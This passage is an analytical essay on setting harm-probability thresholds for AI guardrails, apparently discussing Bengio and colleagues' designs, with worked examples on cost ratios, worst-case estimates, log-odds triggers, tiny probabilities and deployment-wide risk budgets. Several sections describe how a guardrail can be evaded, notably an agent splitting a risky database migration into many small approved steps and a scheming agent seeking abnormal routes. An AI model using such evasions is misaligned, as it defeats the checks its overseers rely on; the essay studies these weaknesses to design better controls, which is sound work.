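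The person doesn't need to share the analyst's prior or dislike ambiguity to benefit from this guarantee. But the guarantee holds on average over all the data that might have come in, so it may not hold for the data that did. It also requires the confidence set to contain the truth as often as claimed. For the 2024 guardrail, meeting that requirement means setting α below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, and nobody knows that prior.

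## What should the veto threshold depend on?

None of these decision theories fixes the veto threshold, C. The usual way to set it is to compare the costs of the guardrail's two errors. Let L be the cost of a missed harm, B the cost of a false veto and p the probability that the action does harm. Releasing the action costs pL on average. Vetoing it costs (1 − p)B on average, because a veto wastes something only if the action would have been harmless. A veto is therefore cheaper when

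pL > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + L).

In the database example, suppose that keeping an abandoned table costs the company $50 in storage and staff time, while losing records it needs costs $49,950. L is then 999 times B, and the threshold is 50 / (50 + 49,950), or 0.1%. The proposed deletion's average risk of 6.9% is far above that.

A company can also use the formula to calculate the L that a chosen threshold implies. If it picks C = 10% because that sounds reasonable, it is treating a missed harm as nine times as costly as a false veto. With B at $50, that values the lost records at only $450. Even a company with no good estimate of L can usually tell whether such a figure is absurd.

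### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if both costs are measured on the same scale. This is easy for storage bills, but in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether anyone can weigh the benefits of scientific advances against the harms of discrimination or disinformation. They describe how maritime regulators, facing a similar problem, used airline revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculated that benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of basic science never shows up as revenue.

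The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that people can't compare as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. But rough comparisons can still settle many cases. If everyone agrees that L is between 99 and 9,999 times B, the threshold is between 0.01% and 1%. They can then agree to veto a command with a 6.9% risk and release one with a 0.005% risk, and argue only about commands whose risk falls within that range.

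Using a single C also assumes that the cost ratio is the same for every action. Blocking an urgent security patch is worse than blocking a routine cleanup, so the patch should have a higher threshold if both could do the same harm.

Finally, the formula compares average losses, which is easiest to defend for decisions that come up often. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want every decision in a long series to maximise expected value. If a guardrail releases ten thousand commands, each with an independent 0.1% risk of causing a loss, there will be about ten losses on average, and the total is unlikely to be several times higher. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that would happen at most once. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the long-run case for expected utility depends on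 which gambles actually come up.

The threshold also depends on the available fallback. Suppose a command can also go to an administrator whose review costs $10 and who never makes a mistake. Review is cheaper than release when the risk p is above about 0.02%, since p × $49,950 then exceeds $10. A veto is cheaper than review only when p is above 80%, since (1 − p) × $50 is then below $10. Commands with risks between those two values should go to the administrator. Real administrators make mistakes and run out of time, so the range would be narrower in practice, but a cheap and competent review can replace most vetoes.

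Other industries also use two thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry considers the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Counting severity twice

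Suppose the company sets C at 0.001 from these costs, and the guardrail compares C with the worst-case harm probability. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, a plausibility cutoff α of 0.01 gave a worst-case probability of 0.40, about 38 times the posterior average of 0.0105. For any action with that ratio, the worst case exceeds 0.001 when the average exceeds about 0.000026. That would be the right threshold on the average for a company that loses about $1.9 million when its records disappear. This company loses $49,950, so the guardrail treats harm as about 38 times as costly as the company said.

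An action one-twentieth as dangerous under every hypothesis has an average harm probability of 0.000525 and a worst case of 0.02. Releasing it costs about $26 on average and vetoing it costs about $50, but the guardrail vetoes it because its worst case exceeds the 0.001 threshold. The company has already allowed for the severity of the loss in C, so using the worst case adds a second allowance that nobody chose.

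Multiplying C by 38 wouldn't correct this, because the ratio varies between actions. It is about 9 for the original database command and 1 for a deletion that every hypothesis gives the same risk. With α at 0.1, the three-hypothesis example has a worst case below its average, so the guardrail would act as if harm were less than a tenth as bad as stated. The ratio can't exceed one divided by the posterior of the hypothesis that supplies the maximum. This limits it to about 100 when α is 0.01, but it could reach about 100 million when α is one in 100 million. The worst-case guarantee may require a very low α, which allows the largest overstatements.

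A defender of the worst case can reply that the extra margin covers errors in the estimate. A neural network's estimate of a small probability could easily be wrong by a factor of 38. Such margins are normal. Koessler and colleagues recommend a "margin of safety" that grows with how serious and irreversible the harm is, and Bengio and colleagues want designers to set the 2026 design's trigger conservatively for the same reason.

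The gap between the worst-case and average harm probabilities is a poor measure of the network's error. The gap depends on how much the hypotheses disagree, but the network could be badly wrong whether or not they agree. The average also already includes the most alarming hypothesis, weighted by its posterior probability.

A designer can keep the two purposes apart by using two numbers. The first, C, comes from the costs and is 0.001 here. The second is a margin for the predictor's errors, which should come from tests of the predictor, for example on problems small enough to calculate the exact posterior. The margin should be a ratio rather than a number of percentage points, because if estimates can be off by two points, no estimate is low enough to show that a risk is below 0.1%. If the exact figure was at most three times the estimate in 99% of tests, the guardrail could veto commands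 whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.00033, a third of C. The designer then changes only C if the database later holds hospital records, and reduces only the factor of three if the predictor improves. Small test problems may reveal little about errors on strange commands, so part of the factor will still be a guess.

Some companies may use the worst case because they want its guarantee rather than the lowest average cost. If the conditions of the theorem hold, comparing the worst case with C ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no released action has a true harm probability above C. That is a legitimate aim, but the company should know that it will lead to more false vetoes.

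### Harms of different sizes

Defining harm as a yes-or-no event, H, treats all harms as equally bad. Suppose a small loss of records costs $1,000, a large one costs $1 million, and a false veto still costs $50. If H covers both losses and the threshold C is 1%, the guardrail blocks a command with a 2% chance of a small loss, even though the expected loss is only $20. It allows a command with a 0.1% chance of a large loss, although the expected loss is $1,000.

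Severity tiers, which set a separate threshold for each size of loss, correct both verdicts. The formula gives a threshold of 4.8% for small losses and 0.005% for large ones, so the guardrail now releases the first command and blocks the second. The 2026 design could do something similar by running its rule on several harm events, each with its own trigger.

Tiered thresholds can still miss combinations of risks. A command with a 4% chance of a small loss and a 0.004% chance of a large one passes both thresholds, but each risk adds $40 to the expected loss, and the $80 total exceeds the cost of a false veto. A rule that adds up probability times cost for both risks would block the command. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators of US rocket launches used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks from debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a combined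 limit of 100 in a million. The combined limit permits a launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and almost no other risk, which the separate limits would have stopped.

Expected harm is a better rule than tiers if the weights and forecasts are good. But it requires a weight for how much each size of harm counts and a forecast of how large the harm would be, whereas tiers require only a few events and a few limits that an auditor can check.

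Designers can also use tiers to express a special aversion to large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry's limit of 10⁻⁵/N² per year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. An accident that kills 1,000 must therefore be ten thousand times rarer than one that kills ten. If only the expected number of deaths mattered, a hundred times rarer would be enough. A designer who adopts a limit of this kind has already added caution about large harms, and should account for that before adding more through α.

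### Absolute and relative limits

A limit can apply to the total probability of harm or only to the increase that an action causes. Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on the increase where AI adds to an existing risk, such as cyberattacks. They insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

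The 2026 design compares the trigger *a* with a relative measure, the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer minus the log-odds if it withholds the answer. Each forecast describes what would happen if the system *made* that choice, rather than what someone could infer from observing it. For example, hospital alarms tend to go off near very sick patients, but setting one off doesn't make anybody ill.

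With *a* = 1, the guardrail releases an answer as long as it multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 2.7. The absolute increase this permits depends heavily on the starting risk:

| Risk if withheld | Highest risk allowed if released | Extra harms per million releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 16,700 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 205,000 |

Suppose H costs $49,950 and withholding an answer wastes $50. Releasing the answer is worthwhile if it raises the probability of harm by less than about 0.1 percentage points. The trigger blocks an answer that raises the probability from 1 to 3 in a million, which would cost about 10 cents on average, but allows one that raises it from 20% to 40%, which would cost about $10,000 on average. The trigger is roughly right only when the starting risk is near 0.06%.

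*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) uses an example from S. O. Hansson for another purpose, but it illustrates the same problem. One substance raises the risk of death from about 0% to 0.5%, another from 1% to 1.5%, and a third from 10% to 10.5%. Each adds half a percentage point, so each causes the same number of extra deaths among equal numbers of people. A trigger set at a log-odds rise of 1 would stop the first substance and allow the other two, whose rises are about 0.41 and 0.05.

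The relative measure has a practical advantage: if the predictor overstates two small probabilities by the same factor, the error largely cancels in the log-odds difference but inflates the absolute difference by that factor. Designers could get most of the benefit of both measures by vetoing when either the log-odds or the absolute probability rises too far. The absolute limit would stop the jump from 20% to 40%, and the log-odds limit would still catch a tenfold rise in a very rare catastrophe. If H is a minor harm such as a lost invoice, though, the log-odds limit would cause needless vetoes.

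Any limit on how much an action may increase the probability of harm also depends on what would happen without that action. Suppose two agents, each with its own guardrail, propose to delete the same table. If each guardrail predicts that the other will release its command, each calculates that releasing its own adds no risk, because the table would be deleted anyway, so both release. Koessler and colleagues worry about the same problem among AI companies, each of which might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

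### When withholding is dangerous

The threshold formula assumes that a correct veto has no downside. The 2026 rule assumes that withholding an output is the cautious option, but Bengio and colleagues concede that this is not always true. For example, withholding a medical warning can harm the person who needs it.

Suppose a hospital system reads a blood test and drafts a warning that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the warning, doctors start strong antibiotics immediately. Without it, they notice the infection six hours later, and the patient's risk of death is 10% instead of 3%. The designers were thinking about overtreatment, so they defined H as a serious injury from treatment. The probability of H is 2% with the warning and 0.1% without it. The warning therefore raises the log-odds of H by about 3, and the guardrail withholds it.

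The obvious fix is to widen H to cover death or serious injury from any cause. Suppose the probability of H is then 5% with the warning and 10% without it. The warning lowers the log-odds of H, so the guardrail counts the change as zero and allows the warning. A plain threshold of 1% would still block it, even though withholding the warning doubles the probability of harm. In this respect the 2026 rule is clearly better than a fixed limit on the total probability.

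Widening H doesn't fix every problem, because the rule treats an answer that saves lives the same as one that makes no difference. Suppose the warning for another patient lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, but the predictor mistakenly estimates the risk with the warning at 11.5%. The estimated rise in log-odds is about 0.16, so a trigger of 1 releases the warning and a trigger of 0.1 withholds it. Designers normally lower *a* to be careful, but here the lower trigger leads to more deaths.

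Comparing the total expected harm of both options avoids this asymmetry. If a death counts ten times as much as a treatment injury, the expected harm from sending the sepsis warning is 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.32 units, and from withholding it is 0.001 × 1 + 0.10 × 10, or about 1.0. The comparison can also include better fallbacks than silence, such as passing the warning to a nurse who will look at it within five minutes. The guardrail should then forecast the harm from that fallback, including harm from the delay, rather than assume it is zero.

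Chemical risk assessors have run into the same problem. A US National Academies discussion of cancer risk warns that deliberately cautious estimates may fail to protect people if avoiding an uncertain risk increases their exposure to a known one.

### Very small probabilities

As L grows, the threshold B/(B + L) approaches zero. If a false veto costs $50 and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the threshold is about one in a trillion. Almost any command might contribute to a catastrophe through some unlikely chain of events, and no predictor could show that the probability is below that threshold, so the guardrail would have to veto nearly every command.

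Many such remote possibilities are probably equally likely whether the guardrail releases or withholds, so they cancel out, which is another reason to compare the two options. But when the stakes are large enough, even a tiny imbalance decides which option comes out better, and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, discussing a similar argument about infinite value, says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the cancellation were exact in every case.

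Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's Mugging. In Kosonen's version, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over a little money. You can't be certain he is lying, and he can always raise the offer until paying has the higher expected value. A guardrail that sums probability times loss could be exploited the same way. Anyone who can write in the company's ticket system could claim that blocking a command will cause an arbitrarily large disaster. Fixing the list of harm events and the loss assigned to each offers some protection, because such a claim might change the estimated probability but can't change L.

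A more general solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat them as zero, however large the stakes. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 for a coin game with an infinite expected prize. A guardrail that did this would not veto an action over a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe.

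The simplest rule, which ignores every outcome whose probability is below a cutoff, fails when many unlikely outcomes add up to a likely one. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each possible payout has a probability below the cutoff, so someone who ignores them all sees nothing to gain. The same thing could happen to a guardrail. Suppose a command is certain to corrupt the record of one randomly chosen customer out of 10,000. If the guardrail treats each customer's loss as a separate event and ignores risks below 1 in 1,000, it ignores a loss that is certain to happen.

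Grouping the losses into one event fixes that example, but someone has to decide how much to group. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that there is no good answer. Suppose a chemical exposes five million people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. In each town of 1,000 people, the chance of a death is about 0.1%, which the town might call negligible. Across the whole population, the chance that somebody dies is more than 99%. Applying the cutoff town by town therefore ignores a nearly certain death. Applying it to everyone affected, now and later, would require forecasts that no real regulator could make. (For a guardrail, this becomes the question of how limits on single actions relate to a limit on the whole deployment.)

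They also object to ignoring small risks completely, even in a single decision. Two playground paints might be identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the rule ranks the paints equally, but the other paint is plainly better. Likewise, a guardrail with such a cutoff would not favor a deletion that makes a free backup first over one that doesn't. Using the ignored risks to break ties would solve both problems, but it would not help if the backup cost even a cent, because the options would no longer be tied.

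A cutoff can also make the verdict depend on when the guardrail evaluates a plan. Suppose the guardrail ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, and a maintenance plan has a 1% chance of reaching a step that deletes a table. The deletion carries a 0.5% risk of losing records. Over the whole plan the risk is 1 in 20,000, so the guardrail ignores it and approves the plan. If the plan reaches that step, the risk is 1 in 200 and the guardrail vetoes the deletion. Under the expected-cost rule, the 1% chance scales down the deletion's benefit as well as its harm, so the verdict doesn't change. Reversals like this violate a standard axiom called Independence. Kosonen argues that these violations expose people who discount small probabilities to a money pump, a series of individually attractive choices that ends in a guaranteed loss. Kosonen considers this a difficult challenge for discounting small probabilities.

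Expected cost, which these examples might seem to favor, can rank a tiny chance of an enormous loss as worse than a much more probable but smaller one. A 9% chance of losing 100,000 records seems worse than a 10% chance of losing 100. If we keep cutting the probability by a tenth and multiplying the loss by a thousand, and each step makes things worse, then after 200 steps a chance of about 1 in 14 billion of an unimaginable loss is worse than the original 10% risk. A cutoff avoids this conclusion, but only because at some step a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the loss, however large. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call accepting the conclusion "recklessness" and rejecting a step "timidity". They argue that the only other way out is to deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

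The best defence of a cutoff for guardrails is the argument in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* that evidence is usually too imprecise to determine the probabilities of very unlikely outcomes, which sometimes justifies rounding them down to zero. The evidence is certainly too imprecise to support a neural network's estimate of a one-in-a-trillion risk. But the true figure could be higher as well as lower. Recording the risk as "below one in a million" would be more accurate than recording zero, and would let the designers decide separately what to do about harms for which one in a million is too high a risk.

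Martin Smith has proposed ignoring risks when they are abnormal, rather than when they are improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) gave three arguments against this in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, and Smith replied to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Even if Smith is right about people, the proposal looks risky for a guardrail on a scheming agent, because an agent that wants to get something harmful approved has good reason to look for an abnormal route that the guardrail would ignore.

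The 2026 design already has a cutoff, in effect, because it clips probabilities slightly short of zero and one. If the designers clipped at one in a million, a rise in the risk of catastrophe from one in a trillion to one in a billion would count as no rise, and the guardrail would release the answer. A rise from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 would count as about 2.3 instead of 16. Designers should choose the clipping point with the size of H in mind, because for the worst harms it determines which risks the guardrail can detect.

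## How does a limit on each action relate to a limit on the whole deployment?

A veto threshold limits the risk of one action, but an agent may take thousands. In the gambling game that Bengio and colleagues used to test their 2024 guardrails, an episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes, which counts as harm. If every step had a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. One guardrail in the test uses each action's true harm probability, so it makes no forecasting errors. With the veto threshold C set at 10%, its agent still had a high chance of causing an explosion.

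If each of n independent actions causes harm with probability p, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that runs 10,000 commands, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk, has about a 63% chance of causing harm. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk of about one in a million per command. Most commands will be safer than the threshold requires, so the actual chance will usually be lower, but the threshold alone doesn't ensure this.

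### Failures with a common cause

If the failures aren't independent, the chance of at least one harm could be as low as the risk of a single action or as high as the sum of all the risks. For 10,000 actions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the range is 0.01% to 100%. The expected number of harms is one, however the failures are related.

A guardrail's failures will often have a common cause, because one hypothesis can affect the risk of many actions. Suppose a hypothesis with a posterior of 1% gives every command a 1% chance of harm, and the commands are harmless otherwise. The average risk is again 1 in 10,000 per command, but the chance of any harm over 10,000 commands is about 1% instead of 63%. If the hypothesis is true, there will be about 100 harms. The first harm would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, so a guardrail could prevent most of the rest if somebody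 noticed that harm in time.

If the theorem's conditions hold, the chance of any harm over n actions is at most δ + nC, where C is the limit on each action. The failure allowance δ appears only once because it covers the whole history. With a δ of 1%, a C of one in a million and 10,000 actions, the bound is 2%.

When harm requires many failures together, it is more likely if the failures share a cause. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If 1% of imperfect predictors make each of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They warn that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. If all the errors came from one blind spot, such as failing to recognize gradual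 flattery as dangerous, the share could be as high as 1%.

### The trigger and the system-level limit

In the 2026 design, the trigger *a* applies to one answer and A_safe to the whole deployment. A_safe is the largest acceptable rise in the log-odds of harm compared with a system that withholds every answer.

Keeping every action below the trigger doesn't keep the whole deployment within A_safe. Suppose *a* is 1 and each of ten answers doubles the odds of harm. Each doubling raises the log-odds by only 0.69, so the guardrail releases all ten answers. If the odds start at one in a million and the effects combine, they end at about one in a thousand. Ten more such answers would make harm about as likely as not.

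The total depends on how the answers interact. The table assumes that each answer, released alone, would double a risk of one in a million.

| How the ten answers combine | Final risk | Total rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reveal the same fact | 2 in a million | 0.7 |
| Each opens a separate route to harm | 11 in a million | 2.4 |
| Each doubles the odds left by the previous ones | About 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |

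Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They make the additional assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment within A_safe, and say that someone must check or assume this for each harm event and each deployment. Under their safety theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded deployment exceeds A_safe, so if the assumption were false, even a perfectly trained predictor would count as dangerous.

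### Dividing up the limit

To divide A_safe among releases, designers need to know how the individual rises combine into a total. For deployments of limited length where this relation is known, Bengio and colleagues suggest either a fixed threshold per release or a risk budget that the system updates as it runs. They leave resets and changing schedules to future work. Suppose the rises simply add up and A_safe is 2.3, which allows the odds of harm to rise about tenfold.

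With a fixed share, each of ten releases may add 0.23, so the guardrail blocks any answer that doubles the odds. This is simple to audit, but the shares given to harmless answers go unused, and the method becomes impractical for long deployments. With 10,000 releases, each share is 0.00023, and the guardrail would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1.00023 in a million, which is more precision than any neural network is likely to have.

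A running budget adds each release's predicted rise to a total and blocks any release that would take the total above A_safe. It would allow three of the doublings, which add up to 2.1, and block the fourth. Harmless answers add nothing to the total, and nobody has to know the number of releases in advance. But small errors accumulate, so a predictor that understates every rise by 0.001 will understate the total by 10 over 10,000 releases.

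Resets restore the full budget at the start of each episode. They make sense if nothing carries over from one episode to the next, as when engineers restore a practice database every night. Otherwise, they can leave most of the risk uncounted. A budget of 0.1% a day, fully used, gives about a 31% chance of harm over a year. An agent could also spread a harmful plan over several days while staying within each day's budget.

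A limit that shrinks over time can cover a deployment with no planned end. For example, a company could allow half of its remaining risk budget each month. If the budget starts at a 1% chance of harm, the company can allow 0.5% in the first month and 0.25% in the second, and the total never exceeds 1%. By the twelfth month, however, the allowance is about two in a million, so the agent can do almost nothing risky.

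The last two examples measure the budget in plain probability. This has an advantage over log-odds because designers don't need a separate argument about how the actions' risks combine. The chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, whatever the dependence between them, as long as each forecast takes account of what has already happened.

### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

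Moral philosophers have studied a similar conflict. Some moral theories hold that killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it would do. People who accept this still need a rule for acts that *might* kill an innocent person. One option is to forbid any act whose probability of killing an innocent person exceeds a threshold. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, objected that such a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.

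Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* retells a case in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and shooting the skier is the only way to save those ten. The moral theory in the case requires killing a deliberate attacker but forbids killing an innocent person who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose a rule forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shooting on its own but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 15%.

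Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why this is strange. If an act is right whether or not you do another, and the other is right whether or not you do the first, then doing both should be right. This principle doesn't apply when each act is right only without the other. In his example, cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both detonates it. Deleting two backups of the same database is similar, and a guardrail that has a record of the first deletion can detect that the second is dangerous. The skiers are a harder case because neither shot makes the other riskier.

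Huemer prefers to give the wrong a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the wrong's probability. The cost-based threshold works this way. In the database example, where a false veto costs $50, the threshold for one command is 0.1%. Two commands that each carry a 0.08% risk have a combined risk of about 0.16%. But vetoing both would waste $100, so the threshold for the pair is about 0.2%, and the guardrail can consistently release both.

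*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) proposes filtering out acts whose expected "duty value" is too low and then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. An agent behind a guardrail works in much the same way. If duty values are additive and the filter removes only acts whose expected duty value is negative, two acts that pass separately also pass together.

Neither approach removes the conflict between *a* and A_safe. A fixed limit on the whole deployment doesn't rise when there are more useful things to do, so enough individually acceptable actions will eventually exceed it. Lee-Stronach proves a general version of the problem in *Morality, Uncertainty*. If a rule gives a verdict on every act, permits some risky acts, and forbids others solely because of their own possible outcomes and probabilities, then its verdict on the same acts can depend on whether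 they are described singly or together. Using the expected value or the variance instead of the probability doesn't avoid this. The 2026 trigger falls outside the proof because it compares releasing with withholding, but the ten doublings show that it has the same weakness.

### An agent that splits its task

Suppose an agent has to move the customer database to a new host and proposes opening it to the internet for 50 minutes. The chance of a break-in, which would expose every record, is about 18%. With the threshold C set at 1%, the guardrail vetoes the command. The agent then proposes 50 openings of one minute each, with an independent 0.4% risk per opening. The guardrail approves each one, although the total risk is still about 18%.

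The relative trigger may do no better. Suppose break-ins take months to discover, and the guardrail's estimate assumes the agent will make the other 49 openings whether or not it makes this one. The risk is then 18.2% with this opening and 17.9% without it, a rise of only 0.02 in log-odds. The 50 rises add up to about 1.1. But if the risk with no openings is 0.1%, all 50 together raise the log-odds by about 5.4. A running budget based on these comparisons would record only a fifth of that increase.

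Tarsney responds to the skiers case by judging each simple choice by itself and denying that a combination has a risk limit of its own. He counts choices by what a person can control independently, so shooting both skiers with a single bullet still involves two choices if the shooter could have shot either one alone. In the migration example, this rule would approve the 50 short openings, and it would also approve the single long one because the agent could have closed the database after any minute. The rule is consistent, but it sets no limit on the total risk. Tarsney admits that he has no worked-out way to count choices and that this may be fatal to his proposal. This problem is worse for a guardrail, because the agent it checks can create more choices by dividing its work.

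Lee-Stronach mentions the option of treating one level of description as the correct one. A guardrail could evaluate the whole migration and reject any step that belongs to an unapproved plan. This works well when the agent has to submit its plan first, but less well when the agent hides how its steps are connected.

The most useful fix is for the guardrail to limit the total risk of the whole sequence. If the limit is 1% and each opening adds 0.4%, the agent would have to stop after two openings, because a third would bring the total to 1.2%. Splitting each opening into one-second actions wouldn't help the agent, because the total risk would stay the same.

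Huemer rejects this reply for criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk from millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit. One jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt and another 99%, just because the second had already convicted someone who might be innocent. This would be unjust to defendants, who are entitled to the same standard. A company doesn't owe commands equal treatment, so it can reasonably refuse in December a command it approved in January, though the people who needed it may still object.

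### Which unit should the limit cover?

A one-in-a-million limit on the chance of harm from each command allows about a 31% chance of harm over a year for an agent that runs 1,000 commands a day. A limit could instead cover a task, a user, a model or a year.

| Unit | Main advantage | How risk can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The guardrail can check it immediately | The agent takes more actions or smaller ones |
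| Task | It covers steps that serve the same purpose | The agent divides one task into several |
| User | Nobody bears an extreme share of the risk | Small risks to many users add up |
| Model | It covers all copies, which may share a blind spot | A new version starts with a fresh budget |
| Year | It can be compared with limits in other industries | Permanent damage builds up from year to year |

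Huemer's objection to limits on the risk to any one person applies to the user row. With a limit of 10%, a soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. A limit per user can prevent unfair treatment, but a deployment also needs a limit on the total.

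Limits on individual models also do not fully cover the risk from several systems working together. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact.

The best unit for a limit depends on how far the harm reaches. If H is an AI system copying itself beyond human control, it only has to happen once and nobody can undo it, so the limit should cover every copy for as long as the deployment lasts. If H is the loss of records that a company can restore from backup, an annual limit makes more sense. Limits on single actions are still useful in both cases because they catch large risks early, but they should be secondary to a limit on the total risk.

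### When the budget runs out

When teams share a risk budget, the risks one team takes can block another team's work later. Suppose a company allows a 1% chance of losing records each year, and the marketing team's cleanups use 0.9 percentage points of that by March. In November, the security team needs to install a patch that has a 0.2% risk of losing records. The guardrail blocks the patch, which leaves customers exposed to the security flaw until January but doesn't affect the marketing team.

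Giving each team its own share of the risk budget prevents this, but some teams will leave part of their share unused while others run out. Charging teams for the risk they use would discourage trivial cleanups, though it favours teams with more money over teams with urgent work. Keeping part of the risk budget in reserve for emergencies is probably the simplest remedy. But if managers can increase the risk budget whenever it runs out, the extra risk falls on the customers whose records could be harmed, and they may never hear about the decision.

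A budget can also run out at a dangerous moment. In the migration example, it stops the agent after two of 50 openings, with the data divided between two hosts. Before approving the first step, the guardrail should therefore reserve enough of the budget to cover the risk of the whole task and of reversing it. An attacker could also use up the budget by submitting risky but acceptable requests until the guardrail has to refuse everyone else. Separate budgets for untrusted users would limit the damage but lead to more refusals for honest newcomers.

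## Who sets the acceptable probability of harm?

In their 2026 guardrail design, Bengio and colleagues describe two choices as normative. They say humans should choose the harm event, H, and that the system-level limit, A_safe, is "fixed by the designer". They also expect designers to specify H, but "designer" could mean the organisation that builds the predictor or the company that connects it to an agent. These would often be different organisations, because LawZero aims to attach its tool to existing models.

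Whoever defines H may have a stake in the definition. Bengio and colleagues list, as one example of harm, a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. That actor could be the developer, the company using the guardrail or a government. If it also writes H, it decides how much power it may gain before the guardrail blocks anything.

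A designer who wants an impressive safety guarantee has a reason to choose a lenient A_safe. The 2026 safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guarded deployment exceeds A_safe, so a stricter A_safe can count more predictors as dangerous. Suppose training could produce any of 10,000 predictors with equal probability. Twenty would more than double the odds of harm, and one of those twenty would raise the odds more than tenfold. If A_safe is 2.3, which allows a tenfold rise, the chance of a dangerous predictor is 1 in 10,000. If A_safe is 0.69, which allows only a doubling, the same training process has a 20 in 10,000 chance of producing one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff but don't try to resolve it.

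Someone also has to review the limit as the background risk changes. Because A_safe is a relative limit, a rise in the background risk from 0.1% to 1% lets the deployment add about ten times as much risk, even if nobody changes the setting.

### Five candidates

In the database example, a developer built the guardrail, a company runs it, an engineer uses the agent, a regulator supervises data protection, and customers would suffer if their records disappeared. Each could claim a say in setting the limit.

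| Candidate | Special knowledge | Incentive | Accountability | Claim to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the forecasts are wrong | Frequent vetoes drive customers away | Contracts, courts, reputation | Expertise |
| Deploying company | Its data, backups and costs of delay | It gains from speed but bears only part of the loss | Courts, customers, regulators | It owns the system |
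| User | How urgent the task is | Wants the command to run now | Employer | May accept risks to their own property |
| Regulator | Accidents and threats across many companies | Visible disasters bring more blame than lost benefits | Courts, legislature | Public authority |
| People exposed | What the harm would mean to them | They may bear the harm without sharing the benefit | None for refusing a risk to themselves | They would suffer the loss |

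No single party can estimate every risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about society's weak points and about malicious actors, so estimating a probability may require them to cooperate. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a separate task, as Jeffrey argued about scientists and vaccines, and being good at estimating risk doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how much is acceptable.

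Companies have reasons to set the threshold too high and to underestimate the risk. After seeing a high estimate, a company can argue that the risk is acceptable. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, but Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to split a risk into stages and have a different outside assessor judge each stage.

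If a regulator fixes the veto threshold C at 1% but lets the company choose the plausibility cutoff α, the company could still avoid a veto by raising α. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the worst-case probability of harm from 40% to 0.1%. The company could also lower the estimate by giving the dangerous hypotheses a lower prior or defining H more narrowly. A public limit on the probability of harm therefore needs rules for calculating that probability.

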